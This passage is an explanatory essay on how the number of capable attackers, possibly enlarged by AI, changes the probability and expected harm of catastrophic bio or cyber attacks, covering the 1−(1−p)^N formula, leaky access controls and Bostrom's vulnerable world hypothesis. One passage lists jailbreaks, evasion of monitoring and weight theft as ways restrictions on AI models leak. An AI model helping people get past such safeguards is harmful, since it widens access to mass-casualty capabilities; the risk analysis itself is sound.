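# How the number of capable attackers affects the chance of a catastrophic attack

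## What does the formula 1−(1−p)^N say, and what does it assume?

Research on catastrophic misuse concerns attacks that one person or a small group might carry out with powerful enough technology, such as releasing an engineered virus or hacking the computers that run a power grid. Advanced AI systems may increase the number of people capable of such attacks by coaching them through work that used to take years of training. How the danger depends on that number is partly a question of elementary probability, which writers on biological and cyber attacks have answered with versions of one formula.

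If a restriction on a dangerous AI capability leaves 100 people or groups able to carry out an attack instead of 1,000, the world may or may not be ten times safer. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) wrote in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that the chance of an engineered pandemic is "proportional to the number of people with the skills and access" to make the pathogen. If that is right, the restriction cuts the risk by a factor of ten. But they also wrote that it takes only one individual to cause significant devastation, which suggests that 100 capable attackers may not be much of an improvement on 1,000. The two remarks are compatible, and which is the better guide depends on how likely each attacker is to succeed.

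An actor is a person, group or state that could carry out the attack and might try. N is the number of actors, and p is the chance that a given actor tries and succeeds within a stated period, such as a year.

The chance that at least one actor succeeds is easiest to calculate by subtracting the chance that all of them fail from 1. If two actors each have a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), each fails with probability 99%. If their results are independent, both fail with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1.99%. Adding the two chances would give 2%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the case where both succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for an intruder with two ways into a network, phishing (a message that tricks an employee) and a software flaw.

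Each additional actor multiplies the chance that all of them fail by (1−p). With N actors, that chance is (1−p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1−(1−p)^N. For p = 1%, the formula gives the following values.

| Actors (N) | Average number of successes (N × p) | Overall probability, exact | Overall probability, exponential approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.995% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
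| 100 | 1 | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% | 99.995% |

For this value of p, cutting the number of actors from 1,000 to 100 lowers the overall probability from near certainty to 63.4%, a fall of a little over a third. If p were much smaller, the same cut would remove about nine tenths of the overall probability.

The second column gives m, the expected number of successes, which equals N times p. This is the average number of successful attacks if the same period could be run many times. It can be larger than 1, so it is not a probability. When p is small, the probability of at least one success is very close to 1−e^(−m), where e is about 2.718, and it depends on N and p almost entirely through their product.

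To derive the approximation, write (1−p)^N as e^(N ln(1−p)), expand ln(1−p) as −p − p²/2 − …, and keep only the first term, which gives e^(−Np). The largest term dropped from the exponent is Np²/2 in size, so the approximation is good when Np²/2 is far below 1. For 100 actors at 1% it is 0.005, and the approximate and exact answers differ by about a fifth of a percentage point. For two actors at 50% it is 0.25, and the approximation gives 63% when the true answer is 75%. In the biological estimates below, p is a millionth a year or less, so the error is negligible. If Np is also far below 1, then 1−e^(−Np) is almost equal to Np, and this is the case in which Hendrycks and colleagues are right about proportionality.

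### Who counts in N, and what goes into p

p is the chance that an actor succeeds, which is the product of the chances that the actor is willing, makes a real attempt, gets the technical work right and avoids being caught first. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that the likelihood of an AI system being misused depends on the skills, resources and intentions of the people who might misuse it, as well as on the system itself. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple chain model of biological risk to compare many poorly resourced actors with a few powerful ones.

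Righetti (2025) gives the fullest breakdown for AI in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which estimates the chance that an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti begins with the roughly 220 million people worldwide who have the money for the equipment and some relevant level of education. He then estimates what share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory, and what share of those would also manage to order DNA past the suppliers' screening, set up a working lab, avoid the police and release the virus. That leaves about 89,000 people, hardly any of whom would want to carry out an attack. Righetti puts the rate of trying at about 0.3 per million people per year for holders of doctorates in laboratory biology, and at a tenth of that for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. An attack has roughly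 a one in five chance of causing an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The resulting yearly probability of such an epidemic is 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

"Trying" here means putting in at least a month of effort. Righetti estimates that only about 8% of people who put in one month would still be trying after twelve. He has no direct data on this, so he draws on terrorist case studies and a survey of forecasters, and uses how long people keep to diets and New Year's resolutions as a sanity check. The estimate is therefore rough, but it shows why counting everyone who wants to carry out an attack would overstate the number of serious attempts.

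Each probability multiplied to get p must be conditional on the actor having completed the earlier steps. Someone skilled and stubborn enough to make a virus is probably also better than average at not getting caught, and experts Righetti interviewed suggested that people who are more likely to succeed may also be more likely to try. If so, multiplying averages for the general population would make p too small. Righetti uses judgement to raise the later success rates for people who have completed the laboratory step, but does not formally model the correlation.

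N and p also have to be defined together. Suppose a million people are capable of an attack, one in a million of them tries in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. If N is the million capable people, p is one in ten million, and m, the expected number of successful attacks that year, is 0.1. If N is the single expected attempt, p is 10% and m is again 0.1. Combining the million people with the 10% treats everyone capable of an attack as an attacker, and gives 100,000 successful attacks a year. The opposite mistake is to count only the expected attempt but still use a p of one in ten million. This counts the chance of trying twice and makes m a million times too small.

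N can be defined in more than one way with Righetti's numbers, and p changes with it. If N is the 89,000 capable people, the yearly probability of 0.15% implies a p of about one in 60 million per person per year. That p must not include the chance of laboratory success, because the headcount already accounts for it. If N is all 220 million, p is about seven in a trillion, and the yearly probability is still 0.15%.

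Some published estimates of N include people who may not be capable of an attack. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members have the means to end it. He defined N as the number of people who can both obtain the weapon and deliver it, which for nuclear weapons is about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, however, his proxy was the roughly 180,000 people who published five or more papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. These people know the techniques, but may not be able to make and deliver a plague.

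*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if 180,000 people each have a one in a million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, civilisation's median lifespan is 3.8 years. The paper then grants that knowledge may be useless without a great deal of capital, and calculates a median of 251 years for 2,755 entities with the same one in a million chance. Keeping p fixed while reducing N is itself an assumption. If the 2,755 are simply the ones with enough money, and the rest never had a real chance, then the average p across all 180,000 was always about one in 65 million, and the 3.8-year median was never correct. The two medians rest on incompatible assumptions, so they can't be treated as a cautious and a bold estimate of the same risk.

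### Attempts rather than people

So far each actor has had one attempt per period, but the exponent counts independent attempts. If 100 actors each make ten attempts, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%, the same as for 1,000 actors who try once each. Counting by actors gives the same answer, because N stays at 100 and p rises to 9.6%, the chance that an actor succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A restriction that removes 900 of 1,000 attackers therefore does not lower this probability if the remaining 100 start to try ten times as often.

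This is why some risk models count actors and attempts separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyber attack, each with entries for the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Across the nine models, AI assistance raised all four, and no single one dominated. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions. When nine security experts estimated the effect of AI on one of these scenarios, they disagreed far more about the actors and attempts, which determine the exponent N, and about the damage than about the chances of success. Anterola and colleagues don't count actors separately and define N as the number of independent attempts or opportunities per year.

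An attempt adds to N only if its chance of success is independent of the others. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that worms and botnets, which are programs that spread or act in huge numbers of copies, typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. If the target's defences stop one copy, they will usually stop the rest, so a million copies count as roughly one attempt. Human attackers vary their methods, but they are limited in number and slow. Lohn worries that AI agents could attack in large numbers and each try something different.

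Lohn's version of the formula is 1−(1−p^n)^N. Here p is the chance that a single layer of defence fails and n is the number of layers, so p^n is the chance that one attempt gets through all of them. N is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each can make in the period. An attacker who uses AI to work faster can make more attempts, which raises N even if the number of attackers stays the same.

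### What has to be true for the formula to hold

In plain words, the formula rests on four assumptions:

- Every actor has the same chance of success.
- One actor's success or failure has no bearing on anyone else's.
- The period is fixed, and neither N nor p changes during it.
- All that matters is whether at least one attack succeeds. Twenty successes count the same as one.

Sotos states all of these assumptions and concedes that N and p are unlikely to stay constant in a real civilisation. Equal chances and independence are no more realistic. Real actors differ enormously, and a single fact, such as whether a method of attack works at all, can raise or lower everyone's chance together.

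The last assumption is reasonable for Sotos's subject, the end of a civilisation, because that can happen only once. But it fits ransomware poorly, because each time criminals succeed in locking a firm's files and demanding payment, they do more damage. Murray and colleagues therefore measure that sort of risk as expected economic damage per year rather than as the chance of at least one attack.

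### Leaky controls

Nonproliferation and licensing are two familiar ways to keep N low. Nonproliferation means keeping a weapon, its materials or the knowledge behind it from spreading to more states and groups, mainly through treaties, export controls and secrecy. Licensing lets the technology circulate, but only among people an authority has vetted. Both have counterparts in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to the most dangerous models. A developer can do this by keeping a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) on its own servers and offering the riskier capabilities only to customers it has checked.

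A leaky control is a restriction on access that reduces the number of capable actors, but not to zero. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would have to measure to tell how leaky an AI developer's restrictions are: how often identity checks pass the wrong customer, how often users evade monitoring, how well the model resists jailbreaks (prompts that get it to drop its refusals), how many accounts thieves take over, how secure the weights are, and how easily someone can get access through a third party. They express the effect of a release policy as a single multiplier, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers and less than 1 for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for openly published weights, which anyone can copy, retrain and strip of safeguards. The values they give are assumptions, and the multiplier applies to expected harm as a whole, so it does not isolate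 the effect of the number of actors.

If a control reduces only the number of actors, letting through a fraction f of those who would otherwise have been capable, then N becomes fN, m becomes fm, and the overall probability falls from about 1−e^(−m) to about 1−e^(−fm). In the example of 1,000 actors cut to 100, f is 0.1. This assumes that the remaining actors have the same p as before, which may overstate the control's effect if the people who get round it are the more determined ones. It also assumes that everyone in N needed the restricted capability. Restricting an AI system can at best return N to what it would have been without that system, and Righetti puts that number at 89,000 for a lone attacker with an engineered virus.

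## When does a tenfold cut in the number of actors matter, and when does it barely register?

A control that lets through one capable actor in ten divides m, the expected number of successful attacks, by ten. How far the chance of at least one successful attack falls depends only on m before the cut, as long as each actor's chance of success, p, is small and stays the same for the actors who remain.

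| Expected successes before the cut (m) | Overall probability before | Overall probability after | Fall in percentage points | Share of the probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 8.5 | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% | 54 | 85% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 63% | 37 | 37% |
| 30 | about 100% | 95% | 5 | 5% |
| 100 | about 100% | 99.995% | 0.005 | 0.005% |

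When m is well below 1, in the proportional range of the curve, the cut removes about nine tenths of the probability. Two actors hardly ever succeed in the same period, so removing nine tenths of the actors prevents an attack in about nine tenths of the periods that would have had one. At the bottom of the table the curve has reached saturation, where the overall probability is so close to its ceiling that a large change in N hardly moves it. For example, a cut from 100 expected successes to 10 makes almost no difference to the chance of at least one.

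The fall in percentage points is small at both ends of the table. At m = 0.01, the chance of an attack is only about 1%, and the cut lowers it by 0.9 of a point. That reduction still matters a great deal if the attack could kill millions of people. At m = 100, the chance stays close to 100% even after the cut.

### The tenth-root rule

The table follows from an exact rule, without the exponential approximation. The chance of no successful attack is (1−p)^N. Cutting N tenfold changes it to (1−p)^(N/10), the tenth root of the original. You can apply the rule using only the overall probability of a successful attack before the cut, without knowing N or p.

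A tenfold cut in the number of actors can matter a lot even when an attack is nearly certain. Suppose the overall probability of an attack is 99%, so the chance of no attack is 0.01. The cut raises that chance to its tenth root, 0.63, which lowers the probability of an attack to 37%, a drop of 62 points. The same cut lowers a probability of 99.9% to 50%, and one of 99.9999% to 75%.

A tenfold cut in the number of actors leaves the overall probability of an attack at 99% only if the chance of no attack was 0.01^10, or one in 10^20, before the cut. That corresponds to an m of about 46, whereas a 99% probability before the cut corresponds to an m of only 4.6. An attack can therefore be "near certain" in the ordinary sense while m is still far below the level at which a tenfold cut barely matters, so an expert who puts the chance of an attack at 99% is not implying that reducing the number of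 attackers is futile.

An overall probability is also a poor way to express a belief in saturation, because it rounds to 100% whether the expected number of successful attacks, m, is 10 or 100. A tenfold cut in the number of actors lowers the probability to 63% if m is 10, but it still rounds to 100% if m is 100. Anyone who claims that a leaky control can't help therefore needs an estimate of m. The rule also assumes that the actors' chances of success are independent. If the 99% reflects doubt about a fact that would help or hinder all of them together, a tenfold cut need not lower it to 37%.

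### Where a cut lowers the probability most

A tenfold cut in the number of actors lowers the overall probability by e^(−m/10) − e^(−m). The derivative of this expression is e^(−m) − e^(−m/10)/10, which equals zero when e^(0.9m) = 10. The fall is therefore largest at m = ln(10)/0.9, or about 2.56, where the probability drops from 92% to 23% and the chance of no attack rises exactly tenfold, from 7.7% to 77%.

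A tenfold cut in the number of actors lowers the overall probability by at least 50 percentage points if that probability starts between about 59% and 99.9% (m from 0.9 to 6.9).

By the same derivation, cutting the number of actors by a factor of k produces the largest fall in the chance of a catastrophic attack when m = k·ln(k)/(k−1). Halving the number of actors has the most effect at m = 1.39, where the chance falls from 75% to 50%. A hundredfold cut has the most effect at m = 4.65, where it falls from 99% to 4.5%. The value of m at which a cut has the most effect rises slowly with k, because it is close to ln(k) when k is large. For a thousandfold cut, it is only about 6.9.

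### Removing one actor, or nearly all of them

Removing one of N actors lowers the probability of an attack by p(1−p)^(N−1), the chance that that actor would have succeeded while everyone else failed. Otherwise, the removal doesn't change whether an attack happens, because the actor would have failed or someone else would have succeeded anyway.

If each actor independently has a 1% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack (p = 1%), removing one actor lowers the overall probability by 0.91 percentage points when there are 10 actors, 0.37 when there are 100, and about 0.00004 when there are 1,000. Each removal lowers it slightly more than the one before. Starting from 1,000 actors, the first 500 removals lower it from 99.996% to 99.3%, while the last 100, from 100 actors to none, lower it by 63 percentage points.

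This makes controls hard to evaluate one at a time. Suppose that m is 100 and that three controls each cut the number of actors tenfold. The overall probability is 99.995% after the first, 63% after the second, and 9.5% after the third. Removing any one of the three would raise the final probability from 9.5% to 63%, because each divides m by ten regardless of the order, yet an evaluator who looked only at the first would call it worthless. The change in m is therefore a fairer measure of a control's contribution than the change in the overall probability.

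The formula also gives the size of cut needed to reach a target. To bring the overall probability down to t, a control has to reduce m to −ln(1−t). For a target of 1%, that is almost exactly 0.01, so the required cut is a factor of about 100m. A tenfold cut is enough if m is 0.1, but the cut has to be a hundredfold if m is 1 and a thousandfold if m is 10. A target of 50% requires a much smaller cut, about fourteenfold if m is 10.

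Sotos illustrates how hard a 1% target is to meet when N is large. He imagines hospitals employing a million people to write viruses as treatments for individual cancer patients. To keep the chance that civilisation ends to 1% over ten years, each person's yearly chance of ending it would have to be below one in a billion, which he suspects is impossible "given human nature". With 10,000 people, the limit would be one in ten million each.

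### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes the best-known argument that a technology could put the world at the saturated end. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a history in which the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that a bomb can be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that history, any inventive science student could soon destroy a city.

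Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. He defines devastation as an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

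The case for saturation starts from the variety of human motives. Some people would use a weapon of mass destruction out of hatred, for extortion, because of a delusion, or just to see what happened. Bostrom calls those who would act to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that they number more than one person in a million. In an Aeon passage quoted by Mind Matters (2021), Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe conclude that once mass destruction becomes easy enough, the ruin of civilisation is "virtually certain".

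Bostrom applies the same at-least-one reasoning to attempts to keep the discovery secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, the excluded physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. The method would become public if just one of them published it to impress colleagues or defy the ban. The chance that secrecy fails therefore follows the same formula, with the people who know the secret as the actors.

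Bostrom gives no figure for the chance that a member of the residual succeeds, so testing his argument means inventing one. If one in a million of the world's roughly eight billion people belongs to the residual, it has about 8,000 members. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of carrying out an attack that would devastate civilisation by itself.

| Cut in the number of willing people | People left | Expected successes (m) | Overall probability |
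|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 80 | about 100% |
| Tenfold | 800 | 8 | 99.97% |
| Hundredfold | 80 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Thousandfold | 8 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 8,000-fold | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |

With these numbers, a tenfold cut makes almost no difference, and a control that stops 99% of people leaves the chance of survival slightly below 50%. To reduce the chance of catastrophe to 1%, it has to stop all but one of the 8,000. This supports Bostrom's view that a world with such a technology would need near-total prevention, in which states watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. As an illustration, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour and officers review it. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

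But this conclusion depends as much on the 1% chance of success as on the 8,000 people. If each of them had a one in 10,000 chance instead, m would be 0.8, and a tenfold cut would lower the overall probability from 55% to 7.7%. Saturation requires an easy means of destroying civilisation as well as many people who want to do it, and the thought experiment assumes that the means is easy.

Bostrom treats the ease of an attack as a matter of degree. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, he thinks most cities might escape and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

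When an attack requires a team of five, the actor to count is the team. If any five willing people could form one, a tenfold cut in the number of willing people would reduce the number of possible teams about 100,000-fold. Real teams form among people who already know and trust each other, so the true reduction would be much smaller, but it could still be more than tenfold.

The at-least-one formula does not fit the "easy nukes" case, because the destruction of one city would not end civilisation. Bostrom says it might take hundreds of people, acting without coordination, to cause devastation. Suppose the threshold for devastation is 200 cities, and each of the 8,000 people has a 25% chance of destroying one. The expected number of destroyed cities is 2,000, so devastation is almost certain. A tenfold cut in the number of people lowers the expected number to 200 and the chance of reaching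 the threshold to about a half. A twentyfold cut lowers the expected number to 100 and makes the chance of reaching 200 negligible. When devastation takes many successful attacks, an imperfect control can prevent it while leaving many capable attackers, although in this example about 100 cities would still be destroyed.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, so he treats each order of magnitude, from one person to a great many, as about equally likely. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If the residual is 8,000 people who all succeed, and the number required is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between 1 and 8,000, then halving the residual helps only if the required number lies between 4,000 and 8,000, which has a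 probability of about 8%.

On the assumptions behind Bostrom's estimate, a tenfold cut in the number of actors would remove about 26% of the risk of civilisation's devastation. That is much less than the 90% it would remove if risk were proportional to the number of actors. Bostrom uses the estimate to argue that changing people's motives is an unpromising remedy, but it would be odd to dismiss a reduction of that size.

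He also favours partial controls more when a technology is new. For the first few years, it may need special equipment and expertise, so only people in a certain type of laboratory can use it. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could then make what he calls a "meaningful dent" in the risk and give the world time to prepare other defences. In the formula, m is still small during those years.

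### Objections to the vulnerable world hypothesis

In his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), written when Bostrom's paper was first circulating, the economist Robin Hanson asked for evidence that small groups can do ever more damage. He noted that many people in technology believe this about guns, germs, computer hacking and other harms, but he had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly's remark that a person working alone today can't kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality and found that the AK-47 rifle was about as lethal per dollar as nuclear weapons. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

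A reader of the post replied that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build, and claimed, without giving a source, that huge numbers of Soviet nuclear weapons were left unguarded when the Soviet Union collapsed. Even without that claim, the cost of building a weapon is a poor guide to how many people could get hold of one that already exists.

Hanson's demand for data is strongest against the claim that some existing technology already makes a catastrophic attack almost certain in any given year. If small groups destroyed an average of three cities a year, the chance of a year with no city destroyed would be only 5%, yet there have been decades of such years. This record is much weaker evidence about technologies that nobody has invented yet, which Bostrom's hypothesis is mostly about.

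Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains why past experience may be a poor guide. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. He knew ordinary explosives well, but the bomb depended on recently discovered physics. Nielsen also sketches a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, where fire is unknown. Once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the example illustrates how a vulnerability might stay hidden but is not evidence that Earth has one.

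Nielsen thinks the underlying question is whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable ways of causing catastrophe. He calls the rough converse of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis, and thinks many people who work on technology assume it without argument. He doesn't think either view can be tested in the usual way, because both concern all possible future technologies. He also doesn't think the laws of physics determine which view is right. A molecule that could start a pandemic is dangerous or harmless depending on what immune systems can already fight off, and fire is much less dangerous to a society with firefighters and fire-resistant materials. So p can differ between societies even for the same weapon.

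If Nielsen is right that the hypothesis can't be tested directly, then there is no measured value of m to justify near-total prevention, and the choice of policy depends heavily on m. If m is 5 or less, a tenfold cut removes at least 60% of the overall probability, and a society might reasonably prefer that to putting a camera on everyone. Total surveillance can be justified only if m is in the dozens or the catastrophe would be so bad that even a small remaining probability is intolerable.

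Hanson also complains about drawing lessons from extreme scenarios. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he worries that it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that more government would cause. In another post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he fears, among other things, that a world government might rot, commit "civilizational suicide", or stop humanity from colonising the universe. He also disputes Bostrom's statement that the downsides of stronger policing and governance are well enough known to need little discussion, and says researchers should look for new downsides as well as new benefits.

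Bostrom's published paper warns that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis provides a reason to favour these measures, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. A reader made this point against *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that criticises the surveillance proposal. The essay's author admitted some sloppy wording but still thought Bostrom's narrower claim was wrong.

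Bostrom also argues that waiting for a specific danger before accepting surveillance could leave too little time, because the system would take many years to build and the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. He suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but concedes that this would itself increase the risk of oppression.

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but doubts that the benefits of Bostrom's remedy outweigh its downsides, and suspects that there are other solutions. One idea he thinks worth researching is "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees that it would protect people's liberties while still detecting catastrophic threats. He does not offer a design. Any such system would have to be very accurate, because in the example of the 8,000 people, missing one plotter in a hundred leaves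 a 55% chance of catastrophe. The protections for liberty therefore could not reduce its accuracy much.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, defends efforts to shrink the apocalyptic residual even if they can't bring it to zero. He argues that its size is not fixed and that totalitarian government is one thing that increases it. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Surveillance could therefore create some of the attackers it was meant to stop. If it intercepted nine in ten attackers but doubled the number of people willing to attack, m would fall fivefold instead of tenfold. Ćirković cites scholarship on totalitarian regimes, but his main illustration is fictional and he does not estimate the effect's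 size.

He gives two reasons why a partial reduction would still be useful. An attack probably needs a minimum number of people working together, so removing some of the willing could leave too few to form a team. A smaller residual would also delay the first success, by an amount that depends on the initial value of m. If m starts at 80 expected successes a year, a tenfold cut lengthens the average wait for the first from about five days to about six weeks.

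## Does expected harm level off when the probability does?

The overall probability is the right guide to terminal harm, meaning harm that can happen only once, such as the end of civilisation. If the harm is H, the expected harm is H times the overall probability, or about H(1−e^(−m)), where m is the expected number of successful attacks. Expected harm therefore levels off when the probability does, although reducing the number of actors would still delay the first attack.

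If harm is additive and each successful attack does harm h, the expected harm is mh, or Nph, which keeps growing in proportion to the number of actors. A tenfold cut in that number always removes nine tenths of the expected harm. Suppose the cut lowers m from 100 to 10, and each successful attack kills 1,000 people. The chance of at least one successful attack falls by only 0.005 percentage points, but the cut prevents 90 successful attacks and 90,000 deaths on average.

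The additive formula, Nph, also needs fewer assumptions than the formula for the overall probability, which requires the actors' successes to be independent. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the parts are linked, so Nph remains correct if one actor's success makes another's more likely, as long as p is each actor's average chance.

When m is small, the two kinds of harm are nearly equal. Righetti's 0.15% yearly chance of an engineered epidemic implies an m of about 0.0015, and a second such epidemic in the same year is so unlikely that it hardly affects the total. Near saturation the two differ greatly, so it matters which one a risk estimate counts. The cyber models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* include the harm from every success. Respondents to the survey in GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimated the probability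 of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in 2026, which leaves out any such attack after the first.

### Caps, better defences and imitation

Many harms fall between purely terminal and purely additive. Suppose each successful attack does the same harm, h, until ten have succeeded, after which there is nothing left to damage. The expected harm is then h times the average of min(X, 10), where X is the number of successes. The table shows the share of expected harm that a tenfold cut in the number of actors removes.

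| Expected successes before the cut (m) | Terminal harm | Harm capped at ten attacks | Additive harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 37% | 89% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 13% | 90% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | about 0% | 90% |

If harm is capped at ten successful attacks instead of one, expected harm levels off at roughly ten times as many expected successes. Cutting the expected number of successful attacks tenfold is nearly useless only if the number still expected is well above the cap.

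Sometimes the harm is capped only for the party counting it. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, point out that insurance claims don't show the exact economic loss when it is below a policy's deductible or above its limit. Once a company's losses pass the limit, the insurer pays no more and the company bears any further losses. An insurer could therefore see little benefit from a restriction that spared its customers large losses.

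A successful attack may also lead people to improve their defences. Suppose that after the first success, later attacks succeed at only a fraction r of the previous rate. The expected number of successes is then

(1−e^(−m)) + r × (m − (1−e^(−m))).

The first term counts the first attack. The bracketed term after r counts the later attacks that would have succeeded if nobody had reacted. Setting r to 0 gives the terminal formula, and setting it to 1 gives the additive one.

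If m is 100 and defences improve tenfold after the first attack (r = 0.1), a tenfold cut in the number of actors lowers the expected number of successes from 10.9 to 1.9, a fall of 83%. If defences improve a hundredfold (r = 0.01), the same cut lowers it from 1.99 to 1.09, still a fall of 45%. So the prospect of better defences after a first attack is a weak reason to treat additive harm as terminal, unless the improvement would be drastic.

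There is little evidence on how much defences improve. Henderson and colleagues cite the NotPetya cyberattack, during which companies that heard about the growing number of victims shut down their computers by hand to avoid infection. They also cite a review of 61 Covid models, in which the simplest explanation for the bad forecasts was that the models ignored how people change their behaviour in an epidemic. Both examples concern reactions that limit the harm from an event already under way, so they don't show how much harder the next attack becomes.

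Attacks can also inspire imitators. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (White, 2013) lists studies that fitted "self-exciting" models, in which each event makes others more likely for a while, to aircraft hijackings, insurgent attacks in Iraq, and terrorism in Southeast Asia and Colombia. If each attack inspires an average of b further attacks, with b below 1, then m original attacks lead to an average total of m/(1−b), including the originals. With b = 0.5, imitation doubles the expected number of attacks.

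A tenfold cut in the number of capable actors would then reduce the harm by more than nine tenths, because it would also remove most of the potential imitators. If b falls from 0.5 to 0.05 along with the number of actors, the total falls from 2m to about 0.105m, or by 95%. But attacks can cluster for reasons other than imitation. Mohler (2013) attributes the clustering of terrorist attacks partly to outside events.

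Imitation and defensive reactions follow a first attack, so they don't change the probability that at least one attack happens.

### Counting only the catastrophic attacks

The formulas so far treat every successful attack as equally severe, but most attacks do limited damage and a few do a great deal. If only a fraction q of successful attacks is catastrophic, each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe is pq, and the expected number of catastrophes is mq. The chance of at least one is about 1−e^(−mq).

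Suppose there are 50 successful attacks a year on average, and one in 1,000 is catastrophic.

| | Before a tenfold cut | After a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successful attacks (m) | 50 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one | about 100% | 99.3% |
| Expected catastrophic attacks (mq) | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Chance of at least one | 4.9% | 0.5% |

The cut removed nine tenths of the chance of a catastrophe, though it barely changed the chance of an attack. So if the chance of an ordinary attack has levelled off, that is no evidence that the chance of a catastrophic one has too.

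Catastrophic attacks can also account for most of the expected harm. If an ordinary attack in this example kills ten people and a catastrophic one kills a million, ordinary attacks cause about 500 deaths a year and catastrophic attacks cause 50,000 a year on average, even though most years have no catastrophic attack.

The calculation assumes that q stays the same after the cut. If a restriction mainly stops amateurs whose attacks would have been small, q rises among the attacks that remain, and mq falls less than tenfold.

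### Attacks the size of 11 September 2001

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this kind of calculation to real attacks. From a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, they estimated the probability that at least one would be as deadly as the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 (2,749 deaths in the database). The next largest attack in the data, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people.

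A single attack is too little data to estimate a frequency, so they estimated q from the death tolls of smaller attacks. They removed the 2001 attack from the data, so that it could not influence the estimate, and fitted curves to the remaining attacks that killed at least ten people. The simplest curve is a power law, in which the chance that one of these attacks kills at least x people is (x/10)^(−1.4). Under this curve, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about 25 times rarer.

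According to the curve, an attack that kills at least ten people has about a one in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749. The database has 994 attacks that killed at least ten people over 40 years, so the expected number that kill at least 2,749, mq, is about 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 32%.

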